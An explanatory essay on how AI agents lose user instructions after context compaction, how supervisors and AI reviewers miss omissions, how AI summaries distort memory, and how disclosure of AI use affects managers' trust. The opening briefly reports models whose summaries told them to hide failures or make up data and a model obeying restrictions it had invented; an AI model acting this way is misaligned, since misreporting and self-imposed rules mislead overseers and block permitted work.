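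Chu describes two OpenAI reports of related problems in larger models. In one, a model followed restrictions it had invented before compaction. In the other, summaries included instructions to hide failures or make up missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's during training, and reports that better grading lowered the rate.

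### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to stop summarising the rules, which Chen calls constraint pinning. The program stores the rules separately, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models. The pinned rules took up about 47 tokens and did not make the agents overcautious. Agents completed 99 percent of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the full history.

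Many programs already protect the system prompt in this way. When Chen put a company rule there, compaction had no effect on violations. When the same rule came from a user's message, compaction raised violations by 50 points, and when it came from a tool, by 33. A firm's rule about euros is therefore fairly safe in the system prompt, but the analyst's instruction to exclude one subsidiary, typed into the chat, is at risk of being lost. Keeping the first message intact also worked in Chen's tests, where the rule came at the start, but it would not protect a rule that a user adds later.

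Pinning works only if the program can identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply if the user changed the subject several turns later. The model adds these instructions to a list, which the program attaches to every summary. The model retained 90 to 95 percent of the rules, and compliance after compaction rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent.

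In the standard version of the test, each inserted rule began with "For the rest of this session", which made it easier to spot than many real rules, such as an exclusion that a user mentions in the middle of a long brief. The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, the type that failed in Yue's inbox, and missed about one in eight of them.

Saving the full history in a file lets an agent recover lost details. Salle and colleagues found that this did not improve scores, though they did not test whether it preserved rules. An agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to look for it. Training may help more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer.

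Pinned rules also need to be removable. Wang and colleagues' extractor adds rules to its list and avoids duplicates, but they describe no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. If the analyst later wanted the subsidiary back in the report, the old exclusion would return after every compaction until someone deleted it.

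## How supervisors check AI-assisted work and what they miss

If the analyst doesn't notice that the subsidiary is back in the client report, the supervisor is the next person who could. A supervisor here is anyone responsible for another person's work, such as a manager, a senior colleague or a professor. Suppose the supervisor read the previous draft and commented only that the final section was too long. The new draft has a shorter final section, its figures are in euros, and it reads well.

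A supervisor who checks a draft against the latest comment is checking the part of the task that a model with recency bias handles best. The supervisor remembers the comment and can see that the draft addresses it. But the rule about the subsidiary is in the opening message of a chat that the supervisor has probably never read, and nothing in the document shows that the rule existed.

### Missing requirements and visible errors

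Reviewers often divide mistakes into errors of commission, which are wrong statements, and errors of omission, which are missing ones that the text needs. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies this distinction to legal documents drafted with AI. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database and find that the case doesn't exist, but can find a missing binding precedent only by redoing the research, because nothing in the court filing points to it. The article concludes that reviewing the output can't fulfil a lawyer's duty to check it, "even in principle".

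Missed instructions are easier to find than missing research. Someone has to search the case law to find an uncited precedent, but can find a missed instruction by comparing the document with the brief, which may be a page long. However, the supervisor may not have the brief, or may not know that the analyst added to it during the chat.

The error in the client report also doesn't fit neatly into either category, because losing a rule led the model to add text, in this case the subsidiary's figures. A reader who knows the rule could find some of them by searching for the subsidiary's name, but the figures look like thorough work to a reader who doesn't know it.

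### How often reviewers catch omissions

The little evidence on human reviewers suggests that they miss most omissions and most factual errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). If each reviewer catches a third of the errors, two reviewers working independently still miss four out of nine. Two supervisors who both lack the brief aren't independent, because they will tend to miss the same errors.

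This result is evidence that omissions aren't always harder for people to spot. But the physicians probably had the patient's message in front of them, so they could see what a reply should cover. A supervisor who reads the client report without the brief has nothing similar to check it against.

Fox and colleagues tested AI reviewers, which companies use because people can't read everything that AI systems write. (The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such evaluations.) The reviewers checked notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write it up. Each of the 495 test notes contained one error. In 293, the researchers had removed a fact that the consultation established, and in the other 202, they or their software had added or changed one. A language model read the transcript and the note, then judged the note. The researchers tried eight versions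 of the model's instructions.

The detection score was the share of flawed notes that the model rated lower than a clean copy, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 50 percent. The eight versions scored 79 to 94 percent on notes with added or changed facts and 50 to 63 percent on notes with omissions.

Asking the model to look for missing information made it flag many more notes, but it became only slightly better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. When one version checked only whether the note was accurate, it flagged 9.6 percent of notes with an omission and 8.9 percent of clean notes. When the instructions also asked whether anything important was missing, those figures rose to 40.3 and 31.8 percent.

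Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test in which models were much worse at spotting deletions than insertions, even with the original document alongside the edited one. They attribute this to attention, since missing text has no keys for a query to match. Inserting a marker wherever text was missing restored much of the lost performance, but a reviewer can't do this without already knowing where the gaps are.

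The explanation is specific to language models, so it isn't much evidence about people. But it does mean a firm can't assume an AI reviewer will catch what a busy supervisor misses.

Counts of omissions also depend heavily on how reviewers look for them. *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of three commercial scribes, reports that omissions made up 23.1 percent of the errors it confirmed, compared with 54 to 86 percent in three earlier audits by human reviewers. It attributes its low figure to its method, since its panel confirmed only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions but 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications. A firm that finds few omissions in its reports may have a review process that misses them.

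### Relying on a polished document

Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or giving the system a task that one shouldn't. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. A supervisor who distrusts AI may still approve a report unchecked because the client expects it within the hour.

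Ibrahim and colleagues argue that fluent, confident writing encourages overreliance because readers take polish as a sign of accuracy, and a language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. They also point out that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other person leaves unsaid. If the client report arrives without comment, a supervisor might reasonably assume that nothing else has changed, because a colleague who had decided to put the subsidiary back would normally have mentioned it. That assumption is unsafe with a model, which can change something without flagging it.

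The standard measures of reliance don't suit long documents. One of them, the weight of advice, records how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the adviser's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a supervisor expects revenue of 100 million euros, the AI's estimate is 140 million and the supervisor settles on 130 million, the supervisor has given the AI's estimate a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. This calculation doesn't work for reviewing a report, because the supervisor has usually made no estimate beforehand and the report contains hundreds of claims. Counting approvals doesn't work either, because it doesn't distinguish supervisors who checked and agreed from those who approved without checking.

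Researchers can measure what supervisors miss by planting errors, because they know what each reviewer should have found. To study context loss, they could give supervisors a report that breaks one instruction in the brief and contains one ordinary factual mistake, and give half of the supervisors the brief as well. If the brief mainly helps them catch the broken instruction, lack of access to it is a large part of the problem. If it makes little difference, the supervisors who have it are probably not comparing it with the report.

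### When a summary changes what a reader remembers

A supervisor who attended the first client meeting might rely on remembering that the subsidiary was to be left out, but an AI-written summary of the meeting can undermine that memory. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) examined how accurate AI summaries of an event were, then tested how a wrong detail in a summary affected people who had seen the event.

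*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarize two 25-second animated clips of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The researchers requested a factual, neutral summary of at least 300 words, and each model summarized each clip five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision, and one stated that the pedestrian had never stepped into the road. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 percent of the central details, and 12 of them added details that weren't in the clip.

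Twenty summaries of two similar clips can't give a general error rate. The use of a lightweight 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, doesn't explain the result, since ChatGPT-5.5 must also have left out the collision in at least nine of its ten summaries. The models may have failed to recognise the collision in the video, rather than recognising it and leaving it out, but the summaries would mislead a reader either way.

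In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, which showed a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. They came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 questions with two options each. The researchers had edited some summaries to name the wrong sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 83.6 percent of people who read an accurate summary chose the right sign. The figure was 44.8 percent for those who read a misleading summary, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

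The accurate summaries may have reminded some readers of the right sign, so the 39-point difference probably combines help from the accurate version with harm from the misleading one. People hadn't forgotten the clip as a whole, since 96.6 percent remembered whether it took place by day or at night. The effect was about the same whether the researchers attributed the summary to an AI or a person, and lower trust in AI didn't protect people. So labelling a summary as AI-generated probably wouldn't prevent the problem.

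The experiment tested the effect of a wrong detail. Nobody read a summary that omitted the collision and then had to say whether the car had hit anyone, so the most striking result about the summaries and the result about memory concern different kinds of error. In the client report example, the closest parallel would be meeting notes that describe the report as covering the whole group. A supervisor who read them might misremember agreeing to include the subsidiary. Notes that only left out the exclusion might distort memory less, but they wouldn't remind the supervisor of it.

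When a supervisor reads an AI-written recap may also matter. SmarterArticles describes a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns in which misleading information distorted people's memory more when they got it just before the test than right after the event. If that holds for office work, the moment before reviewing a draft is a bad time to read a recap.

### When checking is not worth the worker's time

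Someone who knows that AI drafts contain errors still has to decide how much time to spend looking for them. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A worker chooses d, the probability of giving the task to an AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result, both between 0 and 1. The worker succeeds alone with probability p_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. Checking finds an error in the AI's work with probability φ(s), and the worker then redoes the task from scratch. The chance of a correct result is

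p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The three terms cover a worker who does the task well alone, an AI that gets it right, and a worker who catches and corrects the AI's error.

The worker weighs this chance against the effort involved:

worker's value = b·p − ℓ(1 − p) − cost

Here b is the benefit of success, ℓ is the loss from failure, and the cost covers doing the task, checking the AI's work and redoing it if necessary. The firm's value has the same form, but the firm usually gains more from success, loses more from failure, and counts only part of the worker's effort as a cost. The worker chooses d and s to maximise their own value, not the firm's.

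In the main example by Huang and colleagues, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the firm, while the worker loses 6 and the firm loses 12 on failure. The firm bears 30 percent of the worker's effort. The worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Suppose this worker's effort is 2.5 when doing the task by hand and zero when using the AI.

Delegating without checking makes the worker better off and the firm worse off. It lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 on average but saves 2.5 in effort. Success is worth 26 more than failure to the firm, which therefore loses 2.6 on average and saves only 0.75.

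Whether the worker checks depends on α, a measure of how good they are at finding errors. In the example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), and checking costs s. These are the results when each worker chooses what is best for them:

| Way of working | Share of AI errors caught | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, without AI | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| With AI, α below 0.18 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
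| With AI, α = 0.25 | 15% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| With AI, α = 0.5 | 40% | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |

All three workers prefer to use the AI, but the firm benefits only when the one who is good at checking uses it. The firm breaks even at an α of about 0.37. When α is between 0.18 and 0.37, workers check, but the firm would still be better off if they had never used the AI.

A more accurate AI can leave the firm worse off. In one example, a fast worker checks poorly and has a cost of only 1 for doing the task by hand. If the AI is right 65 percent of the time, the worker does the task by hand and the firm gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the worker delegates without checking and the firm gets only 6.2.

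Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the pattern visible, so the thresholds don't apply to any real office. The model also treats all errors as equally easy to find. An analyst who checks arithmetic carefully may have a high α for wrong sums and an α near zero for violations of a rule they set an hour ago and have since forgotten.

The example also assumes that every failure eventually hurts the worker. If a supervisor instead notices only a third of failures and treats the rest as successes, the difference between success and failure for the worker shrinks from 14 to about 4.7. With the other numbers unchanged, checking would not be worth the effort even for a worker with an α of 1, the top of the range in the example. In this model, workers have less reason to check when their supervisor misses most errors, so more errors reach the supervisor.

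### What checking costs in practice

To show how real data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues used a study of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI. They worked through the figures for one clinician on 38 cases, counting a case as correct only if the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right.

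With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. In the model, checking accounts for 91 percent of the remaining time, so it takes about 62 percent as long as reading the X-ray without help. The model also implies that the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. That estimate rests on the difference between 15 and 14 cases, so it would have been zero if one case had gone the other way. The time figures are more reliable, but they come from one person, and Huang and colleagues present them as an illustration of their theory, not a test of it.

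Time saved on a draft is a poor measure of AI's benefit. Here the saving came with two fewer correct cases. A firm that recorded only how quickly the analyst finished the client report would count the hour saved but miss any time the supervisor later spent finding and removing the subsidiary.

### Checking against the original brief

The best-tested way to find omissions is to ask a list of specific questions instead of "is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation, then check whether each was in the note. They tried this as separate steps, in which the model made the list without seeing the note, and as one long prompt with more room to reason. The single prompt flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of those without one, compared with 24.6 and 2.7 percent for the separate steps.

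This is a clear improvement, but most omissions still got through. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The single prompt would flag about 37 of those and 56 of the other 900, so a flag is worth following up. Among the notes it passed, 7 percent would still have an omission, compared with 10 percent before the check, so a pass is only slightly reassuring.

The quality of the list matters. A cruder version checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 percent of the clean notes, because no sensible note includes everything that was said. Both of the better methods also failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another. A reviewer who checked only whether the client report mentions the subsidiary's exclusion could miss an error in the same way, if the introduction still said the subsidiary was excluded but the final section included it.

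These tests used AI reviewers, so applying the method to supervisors is advice, not a proven remedy. For the client report, the supervisor or analyst would write a few questions from the brief before opening the draft:

- Is every figure in euros, including those in the charts?
- Does the subsidiary's name appear anywhere in the text, tables or charts?
- Do the group totals leave out the subsidiary's revenue?

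A supervisor can check for the subsidiary's name in seconds with a search. Checking the totals takes longer, because a total can include the subsidiary's revenue without naming it, and someone has to add up the figures again. The argument in *From Process to Evidence* about redoing the work does apply to that part of the report.

The questions should come from the original messages rather than a model's summary, since summaries often drop exclusions. If reviewers write the questions before reading the draft, a polished document is also less likely to influence what they look for. The memory experiment gives some indirect support for this order, although it didn't test ways to prevent the effect.

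Supervisors can also ask for the instructions along with the output. Few supervisors have time to read a chat of fifty messages and several full drafts, but the analyst's own messages may fit on a page or two. The analyst could send the opening brief and a list of later changes, marking which ones replace earlier instructions. Compiling that list would give the analyst a reason to reread the rule about the subsidiary before the supervisor sees the draft. But sending it would reveal how much of the work involved AI, which can lower a supervisor's trust in the analyst.

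A firm could also reward checking directly. Huang and colleagues modelled a payment proportional to the effort a worker spends on checking, at a rate of 0.2 per unit. For the worker in the table with an α of 0.25, this raises the share of AI errors caught from 15 to 24 percent, and the firm's value from 5.8 to 6.2 after paying the reward. That is still less than the 6.8 it got without AI. The calculation also assumes that the firm can see real effort. If it can see only a completed checklist, it may reward workers who fill in the checklist without checking the work.

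## How supervisors' trust changes when they know AI was used

An analyst who sends the original instructions with the client report also reveals that a model wrote much of the report. In most experiments with managers, professors and other evaluators, learning that AI was used lowered their trust in the person who submitted the work.

### Trust in the tool, the work and the person

A supervisor who says "I don't trust this" could mean the model, the client report or the analyst, and each calls for different evidence:

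| Trust in | What the supervisor assumes | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Models usually do this kind of task well | The model's record on similar tasks |
| The piece of work | This report has the right figures and coverage | A check against the brief |
| The person | The analyst is honest, capable and careful | The analyst's record |

Supervisors who trust AI can still have little trust in the employees who use it. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of the managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 percent of other employees. A manager who trusts AI that much may also think that an analyst who used it contributed very little.

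Context loss is a fault in the work. A draft that includes the subsidiary by mistake is wrong whoever wrote it, and it reflects on the analyst only to the extent that they should have caught the error. However, the most detailed experiments on managers measure their trust in the person rather than in the work.

### A game about reported time

Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published six studies of this question in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. The first four used a game called rely-or-verify, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*.

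The researchers first recruited people to act as workers. Each wrote a social media post promoting a university research platform, using any method they liked, and reported how many minutes it took. Originality.ai, a commercial detection program, then classified each post as the worker's own writing, language model output or text copied from someone else.

Next, the researchers matched these workers with managers recruited online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The managers learned how the program had classified the post but never saw the post itself. They chose whether to rely on the worker's reported time or pay to verify it, with real bonus money at stake.

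Study 1 included 392 full-time managers who had supervised people for an average of 10.5 years. The predicted probability that a manager would rely on the worker was 68 percent if the worker had written the post unaided, 24 percent if a model had written it and 11 percent if the worker had plagiarised it. Managers therefore treated AI use much more like plagiarism than like unaided work.

Hiding the posts strengthened the design because the managers couldn't react to clumsy phrasing or factual mistakes, so the drop must come from what they believed about people who use AI. But the result can't show how managers react to context loss, because no manager read a post that ignored an instruction. A worker who had used AI carefully also got the same label as one who had pasted in the first reply.

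### When relying pays

The manager's bonus depended on the choice and on whether the worker had told the truth:

| Manager's choice | Honest time report | Exaggerated time report |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | $1.50 | $0 |
| Verify | $1.00 | $1.00, if the payment is the same whatever the check finds |

An honest worker whom the manager relied on earned $0.75, while one who exaggerated could earn up to $1.50, so managers had a reason to be wary.

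Let p be the probability that the worker reported honestly. Relying then pays 1.50p on average. If verifying always pays $1.00, relying is the better choice when

1.50p > 1.00, or p > 2/3

Checking unnecessarily costs the manager $0.50 and relying mistakenly costs $1.00, so relying makes financial sense only if honesty is at least twice as likely as exaggeration.

The threshold would be different if the payment for verifying depended on what the check found. If catching an exaggeration paid v dollars, relying would be better when p exceeds v/(v + 0.5), which is one half if v is $0.50 and three-quarters if v is $1.50. Managers who dislike risk would also want more than a two-thirds chance of honesty before giving up a certain dollar. For example, the threshold would be about 82 percent for a manager who valued money by its square root.

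The 68 percent figure for unaided work is close to the two-thirds threshold only by coincidence. The figure is the probability that a manager relied on the worker, while the threshold applies to the manager's estimate of the probability that the worker was honest.

A small change in that belief can produce a large change in reliance, because each manager has to choose one of two options. Suppose managers' estimates of a worker's honesty are spread evenly over 20 percentage points, and each manager relies if the estimate is above two-thirds. If 68 percent of them rely, the estimates run from about 60 to 80 percent. If 24 percent rely, they run from about 51 to 71 percent. The average estimate has fallen by only about 9 points, but reliance has fallen by 44. If the estimates were spread over 40 points, the average would fall by about 18. The 44-point drop in reliance therefore doesn't mean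 that managers consider AI users 44 points less honest.

The distrust was reasonable if enough of the AI users exaggerated. With a fixed payment of $1.00, verifying was the right choice for managers if fewer than two-thirds of them were honest, but it lost money on average if more were.

### Why managers might rely less on AI users

The game concerns workers' honesty about how long a task took. A model can write a social media post in seconds, so a worker who reports spending 20 minutes on an AI-written post is less believable than one who reports the same time for a post written without AI. Some managers may have doubted the reported minutes without thinking badly of the worker in general.

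That can't easily account for everything, because AI users also scored lower on standard survey measures of trust. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for managers' ratings of the worker's competence and professionalism, which suggests that managers weren't simply treating AI users as less able. But a few survey questions capture such opinions imperfectly, so perceived competence could still explain part of the gap.

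How managers found out may matter too. They learned about the AI use from a detection program rather than from the worker, and some may have assumed that the worker was hiding it. An analyst who tells a supervisor that a model drafted the client report might fare better than one whose supervisor finds out from a detector.

Leadership theory doesn't settle which reaction to expect. Dolan explains that social exchange theory treats trust at work as reciprocal, so a manager might welcome AI-assisted work as a contribution to the team or resent it as shirking. Managers also have an idea of what a good employee is like, and by that standard they could see using a model well as a modern skill or as a lack of hard work.

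How long the result will last depends on the reason for it. Bigman and colleagues have warned that studies of current phenomena, such as trust in ChatGPT, date quickly unless they explain the underlying psychology, according to the Hebrew University Business School's *Congratulations to Dr. Yohanan Bigman on the publication of an opinion piece* (2026). If managers mainly object to low effort, the penalty could shrink once they see how much work it takes to direct and check a model, but if they mainly find AI-written text inauthentic, seeing that work might not help.

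### From the game to the client report

By submitting the client report, the analyst implies that someone has read it and compared it with the brief, which is hard to tell from the document itself. The supervisor can accept this or spend time verifying it, much as in the game.

The comparison breaks down at the check itself. In the game, paying to verify settles how long the worker took. In an office, a check can fail, especially without the brief. Suppose p is now the chance that the report is right, L is the cost of sending out a wrong one, φ is the chance that a check finds the error, and c is the cost of checking. If a detected error costs almost nothing to fix, checking is worthwhile when

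(1 − p) × φ × L > c

If a check costs €100 and a missed error costs €2,000, a check that always works is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5 percent. A check that finds only a third of errors is worthwhile above 15 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent, a supervisor with the brief has good reason to check and a supervisor without it may not, even if both trust the analyst equally. Lower trust therefore protects the client only if the supervisor can find the error.

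A supervisor who distrusts analysts only because they used AI also gives them little reason to be careful. An analyst who rereads every instruction would lose as much trust as one who rereads none.

### Task importance, managers' own use and company policy

Meyers and colleagues then tested whether the circumstances changed the reaction. The penalty persisted regardless of how important the task was or whether the managers used AI themselves. Only an explicit company policy encouraging AI use reduced the penalty enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

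In *שימוש בבינה מלאכותית בעבודה פוגע באמון המנהלים*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, בליזובסקי (2026) reports that managers still trusted AI users less when the organisation merely allowed them to use AI.

A plausible reason is that permission leaves the choice to the employee, so a manager can still read it as a wish to avoid effort. If the firm asks people to use AI, an analyst who does so is following instructions, and the manager can infer less about the analyst's character. If so, a line in the staff handbook allowing AI would do little to protect the manager's trust in the analyst.

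A penalty that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. Suppose AI users lose 30 points of reliance when AI is permitted and 10 when it is encouraged, each with a margin of error of 12 points. The range for the second penalty, −2 to 22, includes zero, so the penalty is not significant, but it could be as large as 22 points. To show that the policy made a difference, researchers have to compare the two penalties directly. Here they differ by 20 points, with a margin of about 17, so the policy probably helped, though the effect could be small or large.

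This may explain a disagreement in the press coverage. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, writes that employees who use AI lose trust even at workplaces that encourage it. A small loss of trust may remain at those workplaces, but the study didn't establish one, by either Dolan's account or the Hayadan article's.

An encouraging policy changes how a supervisor sees the analyst, but it doesn't make the model better at following the rule about the subsidiary. If supervisors respond to the policy by relying more and checking less, more drafts with lost instructions will get through. But an analyst who isn't hiding AI use can give the supervisor the brief and the later changes, which makes checking more effective. The experiments measured trust, so they don't show which effect would be larger.

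### Professors judging real work

The managers in Study 1 judged strangers from a single label. Another of the six studies, a field study of academic supervisors, was closer to ordinary supervision. The supervisors assessed real work by graduate students, and trust was also lower when students had used a language model.

This result makes it less likely that the penalty is a product of the game, with its small bonuses and unseen posts. But the result is also harder to interpret, because students who use AI heavily may differ from other students in ability or motivation, and their work may be better or worse. If a thesis chapter ignored advice that a professor gave at the start of the year, the professor might lose trust because of the omission, because of the AI use, or because the AI use seemed to explain the omission.

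Professors also know their students' earlier work, which could protect a student with a good record or make a sudden change in style more suspicious. A manager reading the client report would also have months or years of the analyst's work to compare it with.

### Disclosure in other experiments

Other researchers have found a similar penalty when people disclose their own AI use. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, summarized by Oliver Schilke in The Conversation (2025), disclosing AI use lowered trust, even among evaluators who were comfortable with technology. Schilke suggests that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted could reduce the penalty. Meyers and colleagues' policy result supports that idea, but only for policies that explicitly encourage AI use.

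The penalty depends on the task and the evaluator. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 1,006 people evaluated hypothetical candidates for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used traditional tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI themselves were more likely to see AI users as lazy and rated them a worse fit, especially for manual tasks. For digital tasks that clearly suited AI, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited than the others.

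This seems at first to conflict with Meyers and colleagues' results in two ways. First, managers in their study relied far less on AI users, even though a social media post is a digital task that suits AI well. Second, managers' own AI use made no difference in their study, whereas frequent users in the PsyPost experiment were less likely to call AI users lazy.

The two experiments tested different questions, which probably explains much of this. A candidate who regularly uses AI has a habit that may be useful in the job. The worker handed in a specific post that a model had written, then made a claim about how long it took. A manager could sensibly hire the candidate and still check the worker's claim. The stakes also differed, since only the managers in Meyers and colleagues' experiment could lose money by trusting the wrong person.

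The amount of AI help also matters. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes research in which employees judged supervisors' messages. 95 percent found the message professional when the supervisor had used little AI, compared with 69 to 73 percent when the supervisor had relied on it heavily. Employees often took heavy use as a sign of laziness or lack of care, and it could lower their opinion of the supervisor's ability and integrity.

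Employees' reactions also depended on the message's purpose (Euronews, 2025). They tended to view AI use positively in messages that only gave information, but were much less accepting when the message was meant to motivate people or maintain a relationship. The study used a single hypothetical scenario, and employees may judge a boss differently from how a boss judges them, so the result is only weak evidence of how supervisors would react.

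Taken at face value, the PsyPost and Florida results would put the client report among the safer uses of AI, because it is a digital document meant to inform. But the posts in Meyers and colleagues' game were also digital, and they were entirely AI-written. An analyst might lose very little trust for using a model to tidy a chart caption, but could lose a lot if a supervisor learns that the model wrote every draft.

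### Why employees keep quiet

Many people seem to expect a penalty for using AI, or at least behave as if they do. In *Why your colleagues stay silent about their ChatGPT use*, Anseel cites surveys in which the share of employees using AI at work doubled in two years to about 45 percent, but says workers rarely share their prompts or talk about the time they save. According to USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, research by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers points to mistrust of the organisation as one reason people aren't open about it.

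The figures from Study 1 show how strong the incentive to hide AI use could be. Suppose a manager relies on an employee 68 percent of the time if the work appears unaided, 24 percent if the employee admits to using AI, and, at worst, never after discovering hidden use. If q is the chance of discovery, an employee who hides AI use can expect reliance of 68(1 − q) percent, which is higher than 24 percent as long as q is below about 65 percent. Below that threshold, an employee who cares only about this one decision would do better to stay quiet.

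If a policy of encouragement raised reliance to, say, 60 percent for people who admit to using AI, hiding it would be the better choice only if the chance of discovery were below 12 percent. These numbers come from a one-off game and an assumed reaction to being caught. In a real job, the damage from being caught could last for years, which would make honesty more attractive. The numbers still show why a firm that wants people to be open about AI has to reduce both the penalty for admitting its use and the chance of getting away with hiding it.

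Meyers and colleagues also worry about undisclosed use of AI at work, which Tangermann calls "shadow AI". Secrecy is a particular problem for context loss, because an analyst who hides their use of the model also hides the messages that contain the rule about the subsidiary.

Secrecy also affects which mistakes supervisors connect with AI. If an analyst conceals the model's role, a supervisor who finds the subsidiary in the report will probably blame the analyst's carelessness. The supervisor then learns nothing about how models lose instructions and has no reason to ask for the brief next time.

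### When the supervisor finds a mistake

Managers do react to AI-written work they have read. Tangermann describes the head of a technology recruiting company who received so many obviously AI-generated messages from employees that she banned AI from internal communications. Another chief executive threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. These anecdotes about already annoyed bosses don't show how common the reaction is. Both bosses could see the text they were reacting to, but the managers in Study 1 couldn't.

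When work done with AI contains a mistake, the supervisor may not know whether the analyst forgot the rule about the subsidiary, never passed it to the model, or passed it on only for the model to drop it. Seth and Edmondson (2026), in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, use the term "trust ambiguity" to describe how AI errors make team members lose confidence in both the AI's output and their own judgement. They add that AI's lack of transparency interferes with a team's usual process for working out what happened and who is accountable.

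The transcript can resolve some of that ambiguity for the client report. If it contains the rule, the analyst passed it on, but nobody checked the final draft against it. If it doesn't, the model wasn't at fault because it never received the rule. A supervisor who sees only the finished document can't tell these cases apart and may lose trust in the tool, the analyst and the rest of the report.

Norkin and Kirchner, in *Interpersonal Trust Development in GenAI-augmented Organisations*, likewise argue that generative AI makes people less certain about the reliability and quality of work, which may affect trust between colleagues. They say remarkably few studies have examined how generative AI affects relationships at work.

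Supervisors who know that AI was involved might judge a mistake more harshly, because the analyst both handed over the task and failed to check the result. Or they might be more lenient, because they can blame the model. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying both whether the report follows the brief and whether the supervisor learns that a model wrote it. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in the analyst by 15 points when the report is right. If it lowers trust by 30 points when the report wrongly includes the subsidiary, supervisors hold the mistake against AI users more than against others. If it lowers trust by only 5 points, supervisors have shifted part of the blame to the model.

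Checking a report also affects what a supervisor learns afterwards. In the rely-or-verify game, players find out that their reliance was misplaced when they lose a bonus. In an office, a supervisor who approves the client report unread may never find out that it included the subsidiary, unless the client complains, so misplaced trust can last a long time. A supervisor who checks several reports against their briefs and finds nothing wrong has reason to trust the analyst more, even if suspicion prompted the checks.
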